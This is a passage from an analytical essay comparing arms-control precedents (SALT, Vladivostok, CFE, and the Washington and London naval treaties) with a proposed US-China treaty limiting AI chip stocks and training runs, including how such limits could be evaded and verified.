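The Nixon administration defended the gap by pointing to weapons the agreement did not count. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to Kissinger's office, prepared officials for criticism of the agreement. They put American heavy bombers at about 450 and Soviet ones at about 190. The United States also led in warheads, because it was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs. The notes urged officials to compare the agreement with having no agreement at all. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and could not compete in numbers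 before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, and at that rate would have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The freeze limited it to 62 and did not stop any American programme.

The notes also anticipated the best objection to this defence. The US lead in MIRVs that justified the inequality was temporary, because the Soviet Union could catch up, while the agreement prevented the United States from catching up in launchers.

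### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who distrusted the Nixon administration's dealings with Moscow, based his case on that weakness. "You cannot freeze technology," he argued, according to a newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). With the administration's support, he proposed an amendment asking the president to ensure that the next treaty did not set lower limits for American long-range forces than for Soviet ones. He did not try to defeat the agreement itself.

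According to the roll-call database Voteview, the Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 and approved the agreement itself by 88 to 2 the same day. The House accepted the Senate's version later that month by 308 to 4. The unequal freeze passed easily, but with a demand for equality in the next treaty. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), argues that Jackson wanted the amendment both as leverage in the coming talks and as a standard for criticising their result.

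Even Jackson did not have a settled definition of equality. Krepon quotes speeches from August and September 1972 in which Jackson asked for equal numbers of missiles, then for equal launchers with an allowance for throw-weight (the load a missile can carry), and then for a balance that included bombers.

### Equal numbers at Vladivostok

American negotiators first tried to trade one inequality for another. In mid-1974 President Nixon offered to extend the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, if the United States could have 1,100 MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union 700. The Soviets refused. An American official said at a press briefing on the talks, a record of which is in the Ford Library, that it had been very difficult to relate an advantage in total numbers to an advantage in multiple warheads. Britain and the United States had faced the same problem in 1929,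 when they could not agree how many small cruisers equalled a large one.

In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with the difference as compensation for British and French missile submarines. According to *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought the extra 200 launchers had no military significance. The United States planned to have only 1,976, and building up to 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary. But Kissinger expected trouble in Congress, so he advised President Ford to insist on equal numbers.

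Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet force stood at about 2,500, so the Soviets would have to remove roughly 100. The United States could have 424 more than it planned to have. Equality was possible because the negotiators set the ceiling near the size of the larger force, so neither side had to give up much.

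The deal also left out throw-weight, in which the Soviet Union had a large lead. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had argued for months that throw-weight was the measure that mattered, because heavy and accurate missiles could destroy American silos. He accepted the Vladivostok figures anyway because they allowed the United States to build larger missiles.

Equal ceilings did not secure ratification. SALT II, signed in 1979, kept the Vladivostok principle, but Jackson still judged it inadequate. The United States never ratified the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never voted on it, so its support can't be compared with the 88 to 2 vote of 1972. SALT II would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate, whereas the 1972 agreement needed only a majority in each house.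 Both governments informally observed the SALT II limits until 1986, as they had observed the unequal freeze after it expired in 1977, so neither way of dividing the launchers clearly led to greater adherence.

### Equal ceilings for two alliances

The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings even though they required large cuts. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks in Europe, and the treaty also set equal limits on four other kinds of weapon. The Pact had started with far more tanks and artillery, so most of the weapons destroyed were its own. The Soviet leadership had already decided that it could no longer afford forces on that scale, and it probably would not have accepted these terms otherwise.

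One of the two groups, the Warsaw Pact, had already dissolved in July 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO. Because the ceilings applied to groups, the two totals remained equal on paper but no longer described a balance between opponents. This became one of Russia's main complaints about the treaty.

### American and Chinese computing capacity

The United States has more computing power than China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which Barath Harithas wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. That is a ratio of about 5 to 1.6, with the United States holding 76 per cent of the two countries' combined stock. The figures exclude smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. They understate the American lead in computing power, because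 America's chips are faster on average. More than half of China's were models that Nvidia had modified to comply with American export controls.

The gap between the two countries' models was much narrower, as DeepSeek-V3's place near the frontier in August 2025 suggests. Harithas explains that a country with a third as many chips can stay close because it needs only enough of them in one place for one laboratory to match the leaders. By his estimate, China could already assemble clusters of about 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American ones of the time. He expects this to become harder if a single leading model requires millions of chips by 2030.

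Applied to these stocks, the treaty precedents give very different results:

| Rule | United States | China | Change required or allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, as in SALT I | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | None |
| 5:3 ratio at the American level | 14.3 million | 8.6 million | China may add 4.0 million |
| Equality at the higher level, close to Vladivostok | 14.3 million | 14.3 million | China may add 9.7 million |
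| Equality at the lower level | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | United States removes 9.7 million |

Equality at the higher level would be easiest for both governments to accept, but it would let China triple its stock, which defeats the purpose of a cap. Equality at the lower level would require the United States to give up 68 per cent of its chips. The Soviet Union accepted lopsided cuts in 1990, when its economy was failing and its alliance was dissolving, but the United States is under no such pressure.

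A freeze would preserve the American lead and leave China where Japan was after 1922, with a smaller number that domestic opponents could hold against the government. Both older treaties suggest ways to make the smaller number easier to accept. The Interim Agreement lasted only five years and stated that its terms would not prejudice those of a later agreement, so accepting the smaller number did not make it permanent. Japan received the limit on bases in return. China might similarly be offered relief from export controls on chips for civilian use, though that would be hard to combine with a freeze on the total.

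The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mostly avoids dividing the stock of chips, because it sets the same ceiling on each training run for every party. This is formally the equality that Jackson demanded. The ceiling would also remove the advantage that Harithas expects large chip stocks to bring by 2030, since both countries already have far more chips than a run of the permitted size requires.

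The United States could still complete more runs than China. If every chip in the projection were an H100 working at half its theoretical speed, the American stock could complete about 220,000 runs of the maximum size in a year and the Chinese stock about 72,000. Researchers find better training methods largely by trying many variations, so the country with more chips could test more of them and get a more capable model out of the same 10^24 FLOP. The draft's approval rule for smaller runs and its restrictions on research would narrow this advantage. If negotiators dropped those provisions to make the treaty easier to sign, the per-run limit would favour the United States as long as it kept its lead in chips.

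## Deciding which weapons fall inside the ceiling and taking the opening inventory

Equal ceilings produce equal forces only if both sides count the same weapons. Most of the treaties had a borderline case, a weapon whose owner could gain by keeping it out of the count. Where a treaty required cuts, negotiators also had to agree on how many weapons each party held at the start, because that figure determined how many it had to destroy.

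### Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a capital ship as any other warship above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less, with guns no larger than 8 inches, met neither definition, so a navy could build any number of them. Larger carriers counted towards fixed totals, which the U.S. Navy gives as 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

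The gap probably looked harmless in 1922. Carriers were still experimental, and the treaty encouraged large ones by letting each party convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. Japan used about two-thirds of its carrier tonnage allowance on two such conversions. In November 1929 it began building *Ryūjō*, which its designers planned at about 8,000 tons so that it would not count against the allowance.

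This was lawful, and the other powers responded by changing the definition. The London treaty of 1930, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, counted carriers of any displacement, and its Article 4 also barred guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less. *Ryūjō* was still under construction when the rule changed, and Japan built no more carriers of its kind. The correction was easy because only one ship had used the loophole. Changing the definition could not solve the problem of ships that weighed more than their owners declared, as some Japanese cruisers did.

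### The SS-19 and the undefined "heavy" missile

The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from converting launchers for "light" land-based missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans wanted this rule because a heavy missile could carry enough accurate warheads to threaten their silos. But the agreement defined neither word, because the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition.

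On the day of signing, the American delegation recorded its own definition of a heavy missile. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, an American non-profit, the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The two delegations did agree that neither side would significantly enlarge its silos, which meant increasing their dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

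The Soviet Union then began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, a much bulkier missile with about three times the payload and six warheads. When the United States raised the matter in 1975, the Soviet side could answer that it had never accepted the American definition. The US government acknowledged that the new missile did not violate the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* attributed the undefined terms to Soviet strategic interests, not to an accident of the negotiations. That reading is plausible, since Soviet engineers were already developing the SS-19 in 1972, but the Americans also knew the terms were undefined when they signed.

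SALT II (the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979) finally defined a heavy missile as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile deployed by either side at signature. The heaviest light missile by then was the SS-19, which had caused the dispute, so it set the upper limit of the light category.

SALT II also made the silo rule more precise. The earlier wording did not make clear whether an owner could make a silo both 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so widening it by 15 per cent adds 32 per cent to its volume, and doing both adds 52 per cent. The new rule let the volume grow by up to 32 per cent, however the owner achieved it, measured from the silo's dimensions in May 1972 or when it entered service, whichever was later. Percentage limits were still causing disputes in the 1980s, when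 the two governments argued over whether the SS-25 was a new missile.

### The Backfire bomber

SALT II named the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as heavy bombers. It also covered future types that could do the same job, and any type equipped with cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres. The Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was already in service but not on the list.

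The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Soviet Backfire bomber counted under the SALT II ceiling because it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way and landed in a third country. The Soviet government replied that it was a medium-range aircraft for use against Europe, China and ships at sea. Both descriptions were accurate, since a bomber's range depends on its load, its flight path and whether it refuels in the air.

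The negotiators left the Backfire out of the treaty and dealt with it in a separate statement. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave President Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not enable the aircraft to strike American territory, by refuelling or otherwise, and would not increase its production rate, which he confirmed was no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments.

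At that rate, Soviet factories could add almost 200 Backfires before SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, nearly a tenth of the ceiling of 2,250 missiles and bombers. The assurance limited the size of the exception, which the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber did not do by itself. But it was harder to verify than a count, because satellites can photograph parked aircraft but not a production rate or an intention to refuel.

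The CFE Treaty did not need to separate long-range from medium-range aircraft, so it listed the Tupolev-22M as a combat aircraft. However, a separate political declaration covered the navy's land-based Tupolev-22Ms.

### Armoured vehicles that looked like limited ones

Armies build many kinds of vehicle on the same chassis. An armoured personnel carrier that takes infantry into battle can look almost identical from outside to a mobile radio station or command post. If the CFE Treaty had counted all these vehicles, armies would have had to give up infantry transport to keep their radio vehicles, but exempting support vehicles by their stated purpose would have let armies relabel troop carriers as support vehicles.

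The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) names each limited type and provides that all versions of it count, except those on a separate list of "look-alikes", which must be unable to carry an infantry squad. Each government had to supply photographs of its vehicles, including interior views of the look-alikes showing how they differed. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could have the doors opened and look in from outside, though the owner could cover sensitive equipment.

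A weapon excluded from one of the treaty's categories could still count in another. The American M106, a version of the M113 personnel carrier, was on the look-alike list, but its 107-millimetre mortar counted as artillery.

The treaty had a separate rule for the Soviet MT-LB, a light armoured vehicle that could carry either infantry or ammunition. It counted as a personnel carrier, but within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force its owner could convert it into an uncounted look-alike by removing the seats along the left side and welding ammunition racks to the wall and floor at six or more points. The 1991 settlement later used this conversion.

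### Weapons moved east of the Urals

The CFE Treaty applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. According to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), each party had to destroy or convert the weapons it held in that area above its limits, based on its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater. A party could therefore reduce its obligation by moving tanks out of the area before signing, but not after.

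The Soviet Union moved an enormous number of weapons. The figures below combine Soviet holdings reported in an official history of US inspections, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, and in the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

| Weapon | In treaty area, July 1988 | In treaty area, November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals, January 1989 to November 1990 | Pledged for destruction or conversion beyond the Urals |
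|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 | 6,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 | 1,500 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 57,300 | 14,500 |

The Soviet Union's share of the tank ceiling was 13,150, so it had to remove about 7,500 tanks based on the November 1990 figure. If the treaty had used the July 1988 figure, the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 28,400, though it could fairly have asked for credit for the 4,000 or more tanks it said it had destroyed, exported or converted in the meantime.

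Of the weapons moved east, 20,800 went to units there and 29,500 went into storage. The army set aside 7,000 artillery pieces for replacement and repair. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written shortly before the signing, complained that Moscow would now destroy less than half of what people had expected.

These movements were lawful because the treaty did not yet exist and its area stopped at the Urals. The Soviet Union was withdrawing from Eastern Europe in any case, and it had disclosed the movements. General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, described many of them at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and on 13 October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent Secretary of State James Baker a letter with figures.

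The data exchange on 18 November, the day before the signing, still caused alarm. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the number of Soviet units and sites open to routine inspection had fallen from about 1,500 to under 1,000, though the Soviet ambassador to the talks had spoken of 1,600 weeks before. American officials told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons were missing from the declaration. By January 1991, US intelligence had cut that estimate to 2,000 or 3,000, and the dispute over the total faded.

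### Divisions reassigned to the navy

A smaller group of weapons caused a more serious dispute. The Soviet Union left more than 6,000 weapons west of the Urals out of its declaration, arguing that they belonged to organisations the treaty did not cover. The army had transferred three motor rifle divisions (infantry with armoured vehicles) to naval command, and the navy had also created a new coastal defence force.

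In February 1991 Moscow corrected its data and accepted that some of the omitted weapons counted, including those held by DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training. Almost 5,500 remained in dispute:

| Organisation | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
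| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The Soviet defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, argued that the naval weapons might belong in a future treaty on naval forces but not in this one. His argument had some basis, since the negotiators had kept naval forces out of the talks. For the Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded nuclear missiles, Moscow relied on the treaty's exemption for certain vehicles used in internal security.

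The other 21 signatories relied on the wording of Article III. The article counts every weapon of the five kinds within the area unless one of seven exceptions applies, such as those for weapons in museums, in transit or awaiting export. None of the exceptions mentions naval infantry or coastal defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* sets out the American government's view that a party claiming an exemption had to prove it.

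Based on the treaty's text, the West had a much stronger case on the naval weapons, because it counted tanks by type and location, regardless of who commanded them. The case on the rocket forces was weaker because the treaty had an exception for security troops and the vehicles had a plausible guard role. The Soviet Union never conceded either point.

Western governments would not ratify the treaty until the dispute was settled. James Woolsey, the American negotiator, flew to Moscow in December 1990 and had an angry exchange with Yazov. On 14 February 1991, Baker announced that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. When the new Soviet foreign minister asked Baker in March to reconsider, Baker replied that of 22 signatories "only one has changed the rules". Gorbachev finally sent General Moiseyev to Washington in May. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks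 on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Moiseyev had orders not to come home until the problem was resolved.

### The settlement of 14 June 1991

The agreement took the form of statements that all 22 signatories made at an extraordinary conference in Vienna. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) was legally binding but stood outside the treaty, so Moscow could accept the obligations without admitting that the treaty had imposed them. It had these main terms:

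- The naval infantry and coastal defence forces kept their weapons, up to the numbers declared in November 1990.
- The Soviet Union would make matching cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, so that its total stayed within the treaty's limits.
- The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 personnel carriers outside the count, but no other weapons of the limited kinds.
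- In future, all land-based weapons of the five kinds would count "irrespective of assignment", unless a specific exemption applied.

The matching cuts were less severe than they looked. The Soviet Union had to destroy only half of the tanks and artillery in the treaty area, and it could withdraw the rest if it destroyed an equal number elsewhere. It could meet 753 of the armoured vehicle cuts by converting MT-LBs into look-alikes. The negotiators were still exact about the numbers. Half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, Soviet officials called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

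In a separate statement, the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to use the weapons it had moved there to create a strategic reserve, or store them in sets ready for whole units. These promises were only politically binding. Other governments could not send inspectors, but the Soviet Union had to give notice and leave enough visible evidence to confirm the destruction by satellite.

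This pledge covered 14,500 weapons, a quarter of those moved. The treaty's cuts, the matching cuts and the pledge together covered about 14,500 tanks, roughly half as many as the July 1988 figure would have required. Western governments recovered this much because the Soviet Union wanted the treaty ratified while its position was collapsing. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two superpowers had settled a 22-party dispute between themselves.

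### Lists, exchanges of data and the baseline date

Named lists worked well when the parties could update them. SALT II's list of bombers settled the status of the B-52 but left the Backfire to a side statement. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE) required a government to notify the others when a new type or version entered service, and the parties had to begin updating the lists within 60 days. The treaty provides that these updates are not amendments, so they did not need ratification in 22 countries.

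CFE also guarded against the abuse of exemptions by requiring a party's use of them to match its normal practice. The American commentary gives the example of a state that had long kept about 50 tanks for research and suddenly declared 500. Such a rule needs a record of past behaviour, so it works best when the parties exchange data early.

Exchanging data at signature exposed the Soviet reclassification before anyone had ratified, when other governments could still refuse to proceed. After entry into force, they would have had to choose between tolerating the omission and ending a working treaty. But an exchange at signature is too late to prevent transfers during the talks. CFE negotiations opened in March 1989, and a baseline of January 1989 would have covered nearly all the weapons that were later moved east.

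With an earlier baseline, the parties must agree on holdings that inspectors can no longer count, and a state that has scrapped weapons since then needs a way to prove it. CFE's withdrawal clause partly substituted for an earlier baseline. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a party could leave the treaty on 150 days' notice if another party built up weapons of the types it limited, but outside its scope, on a scale that threatened the balance in Europe. The treaty's regional limits on the northern and southern flanks also raised problems over where weapons were located.

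### The chip register in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would begin its inventory after entry into force. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

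Several of these rules would close gaps that caused problems under CFE. The register covers all clusters within a party's jurisdiction, including those that belong to the armed forces. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, whereas CFE exempted decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal. The draft also aims at worldwide membership and denies AI chips to states that stay outside, which would leave fewer places outside the treaty to send chips.

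The draft forbids parties to split up, hide or reassign chips so that a cluster falls below the limit. Without this ban, the owner of 10,000 H100s could divide them into 625 groups of 16, none of which would have to be registered. But the ban would begin only when the agreement took effect, so owners could lawfully disperse their chips during the negotiations, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks. The draft's definition of a cluster would still cover some of the dispersed chips, because it includes chips in one place, chips joined by fast connections and chips networked to work on the same task. Three standard servers of eight H100s each in one building would count as a cluster even if nobody had connected them.

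Small errors in the register could also matter more than under CFE. In January 1991, US intelligence still could not account for 2,000 or 3,000 weapons, about 3 or 4 per cent of the 71,645 that the Soviet Union had declared, including aircraft and helicopters. NATO could accept that uncertainty because so few extra tanks would not have decided a war. A 3 per cent error in the projected American stock of 14.3 million AI chips would be more than 400,000 chips, enough for four clusters of 100,000.

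A baseline date before the talks would be easier to set for chips than it was for tanks. The Soviet state built its own tanks and kept the records, but most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, and their designers sell them worldwide. Production and sales records could show roughly how many chips had reached each country by a given date. These records would be less useful for counting smuggled chips and chips made in China.

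Scher and colleagues also consider registering the largest sites first. Clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would match the order in which intelligence agencies can find them, but would give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

### Defining chips and training runs

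The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI, though other hardware may qualify if it can be effectively repurposed. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex and admit that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They rely mainly on capacity, so a cluster falls under the rules if its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The memory test makes it harder to escape the rules by using slower chips with large memories, which could still take part in a training run spread over many sites.

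This approach is closer to SALT II's weight limit for missiles than to CFE's lists. It would cover a new chip as soon as it appeared, without anyone having to add it to a list. But designers could keep chips under a purely numerical threshold, so a list could supplement the rule by naming products that the parties agreed to count regardless of their measured speed.

The definition of a training run covers any computation that adjusts an AI system's parameters by a learning or search method, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Changing only the prompt, the text a user gives the model, does not count.

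The definition does not specify when one run ends and another begins. A developer could take a model that predates the agreement and post-train it ten times, each time staying just under the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, for a total of almost 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but they would be relying on their own judgement because the text gives no rule. The parties could close this gap by counting all training on a model and its descendants together, but they would also have to define "descendant".

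Older models create a similar problem with dates. Large new training runs would become illegal on the first day, but the register might not arrive until the 120th. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at half its theoretical speed performs 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. Its owner could train a prohibited model before the register arrived and claim it predated the agreement. A data exchange at signature could reduce this risk if developers deposited a cryptographic fingerprint of each existing model, a short code calculated from its weights that does not reveal them. The owner of a large model without a fingerprint on file would then have to account for it in some other way.

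The draft would also let its technical body authorise runs above the limit for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, subject to an American or Chinese veto. The article that creates these exemptions has no test like CFE's normal-practice rule. If a laboratory that had never worked on medicine applied to train a large medical model, inspectors would have no agreed standard for treating the request as suspicious.

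## Cruisers after the battleship limits of 1922

Cruisers are the best-known case of substitution in arms control. They were smaller and faster than battleships, and they scouted for the fleet and protected or hunted merchant ships. The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but set no total for smaller warships. By April 1930 the five naval powers had laid down 48 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches, a type that had hardly existed when they signed the treaty. Historians disagree about how much of this building the treaty caused.

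### Where the figure of 10,000 tons came from

Hughes's opening plan would have limited smaller ships in much the same way as battleships. But France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain replied that it then could not limit the cruisers and destroyers that were its main defence against them, according to *Peace and Disarmament*. Britain also believed that it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, according to Naval Gazing. In December 1921 Hughes gave up on limiting total tonnage and proposed a limit on each ship instead. Under the treaty text printed by H.M. Stationery Office, no warship other than a capital ship or carrier may exceed 10,000 tons, and no new one may carry guns larger than 8 inches.

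The model for the treaty's cruiser limit was the British Hawkins class, designed during the First World War to search distant oceans for German raiders. These ships displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. American officers serving in London admired them, and in 1920 the US Navy's General Board considered a plan for ten "scout cruisers" of 10,000 tons. The Board later settled on a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots, because the Navy had few bases in the Pacific. The treaty's limit of 10,000 tons was therefore slightly above the displacement of the British ships and equal to what American admirals already wanted.

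### How an upper limit became the standard design

Most cruisers of the previous decade had displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. America's newest, the Omaha class, displaced 7,050. The treaty set no total allowance for cruiser tonnage, so only cost discouraged a navy from building each ship to the limit. A larger cruiser also had an advantage in a duel, since its 8-inch shells weighed 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell weighed 100. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) explained that navies felt they had to have these ships "because they are the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class", and because other navies had them.

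Designers could not fit eight or more 8-inch guns, high speed, long range and good armour within the 10,000-ton limit, and at first they mostly sacrificed the armour. The first two French ships were virtually unprotected, according to Weapons and Warfare. British engineers could not get the guns to keep up a high shell velocity for more than a few rounds, and in February 1926 the Admiralty's controller suggested going back to 7 or 7.5 inches. According to Braisted, Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, later called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" that broke the rules of good design.

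All five navies built it anyway:

| Power | 8-inch cruisers laid down, February 1922 to April 1930 | Designed to the 10,000-ton limit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 15 | 13 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 |
| United States | 10 | 10 |
| France | 6 | 6 |
| Italy | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 42 |

The exceptions were four early Japanese ships of about 7,100 tons each and two British ones that the Admiralty made smaller to save money.

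In 1927 Time magazine put the price of a treaty cruiser at about $10 million, so the 48 cost very roughly $480 million. Politicians in each country argued over the money. The British naval staff asked for 17 of the ships in 1923. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin promised several, partly to relieve unemployment in the shipyards, and the Labour government that followed cut the next order from eight to five. After Baldwin returned to office, his chancellor of the exchequer, Winston Churchill, opposed building more, but Baldwin gave way to the Admiralty. The Japanese finance minister cut 50 million yen from the navy's estimates for 1925 but kept the cruisers. The US Congress authorised eight cruisers in 1924 but was slow to pay for them. By mid-1927 the United States had laid down two, and the British Empire was building thirteen.

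### The Geneva conference of 1927

President Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the Washington ratio to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. The British, American and Japanese delegates met from 20 June to 4 August 1927 but did not reach an agreement.

The United States proposed capping each navy's total cruiser tonnage at 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Each navy could divide its tonnage into ships as it liked. According to *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014), Britain planned to separate heavy cruisers from light ones and limit only the number of heavy ones. The Admiralty also wanted smaller battleships with a longer service life, and hoped to save money on each ship without weakening the empire's defences.

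The two plans were incompatible because of their numbers as well as pride. Britain asked for 70 to 75 cruisers, which the American delegates estimated would total 600,000 tons. Under the American ceiling of 300,000 tons, 70 ships would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. Building all 70 to the Washington limit would have cost Britain about $700 million at *Time*'s price. Britain therefore needed small cruisers, and it needed other navies to build few of the large ones that could sink them.

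The U.S. Naval Institute article of 1931 argued that the United States needed cruisers of 9,000 tons or more, while Britain could use cruisers of 6,500 tons because it had fuelling stations around the world. The United States also had reason to want heavier guns. According to Braisted, Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers as the United States, and the Washington treaty let their owners strengthen the decks in peacetime for 6-inch guns. An armed liner might match a light American cruiser, but a heavy cruiser could outgun the liner.

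The chief American delegate, Hugh Gibson, told reporters that the 7,500-ton cruisers on offer would give his country "a woolly-lamb fleet, a kitten fleet", according to Time's *Cruiser Crux*. The Sun (Auckland)'s *Geneva Conference Fails* (1927) reported that William Bridgeman, the head of the Admiralty, said he could not understand why the Americans wanted so many large ships. The Americans eventually went up to a total of 400,000 tons. Admiral Jones, their naval expert, assumed that they could use 250,000 tons of this for 25 heavy cruisers, which was what Britain wanted to prevent. Japan wanted much lower totals than Britain. Time's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the Americans could have accepted either level, but that Britain and Japan were too far apart.

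A later history from the U.S. Naval Institute also blames bad temper, poor preparation and the absence of political leaders with a stake in the result. This explanation has some merit, because Britain accepted 50 cruisers only two years later, under a different prime minister. But Szudarek finds that most British ministers in 1927 thought a breakdown of the talks would be less bad than accepting the American terms.

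The failure led to more building. In February 1927 Ronald Campbell of the British Foreign Office had warned that, in American politics, "if no agreement is reached, the case for building is unassailable". He was right, and two years later the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them heavy.

### The London settlement of 1930

The British and American governments moved closer to agreement in 1929 during their talks over the yardstick. The treaty they signed with Japan in London the next year, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, combined their two Geneva plans. It set a total, as the Americans had wanted, and separated heavy cruisers from light ones at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches, as the British had wanted.

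| | Heavy cruisers | Heavy tonnage | Light tonnage | All cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

The treaty allowed Britain and Japan only as many heavy cruisers as they had already laid down, so neither could add more. Japan's tonnage limit corresponds to four ships of 7,100 tons and eight of 10,000. The United States could add eight ships to its ten, for a total of 18, five fewer than it had planned.

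The treaty also let the United States exchange each of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones. This figure comes from matching the British total. If the Americans exchanged all three, they would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, which together is within two tons of Britain's tonnage. The negotiators had set a rate for these three ships instead of a general formula for comparing heavy and light cruisers.

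As a concession to Japan, the Americans promised not to complete their sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, their seventeenth before 1937 and their eighteenth before 1938. Japan would have about 72 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, and the ratio would fall to 60 per cent only after the treaty had expired.

The parties tried to stop navies from moving tonnage between the categories. In an exchange of notes, they agreed that a navy could replace an old heavy cruiser only with a heavy one, and a light cruiser only with a light one. But they allowed transfers between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the category that received the tonnage.

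### Large cruisers with 6-inch guns

The new rules defined a light cruiser by its guns but set no separate size limit for it. The Washington limit of 10,000 tons still applied, so a navy that had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers could build a light cruiser just as large and arm it with smaller guns.

The U.S. Naval Institute article of September 1931 predicted that a fast ship with enough 6-inch guns could close with a heavy cruiser and overwhelm it, because a 6-inch gun fired two or three times as fast as an 8-inch gun. The shell weights support this argument. A heavy cruiser with ten 8-inch guns fired 2,500 pounds in one salvo, and in the same time a ship with fifteen 6-inch guns could fire between 3,000 and 4,500 pounds. The lighter shells had a shorter effective range and pierced less armour, so the light cruiser had to get close first.

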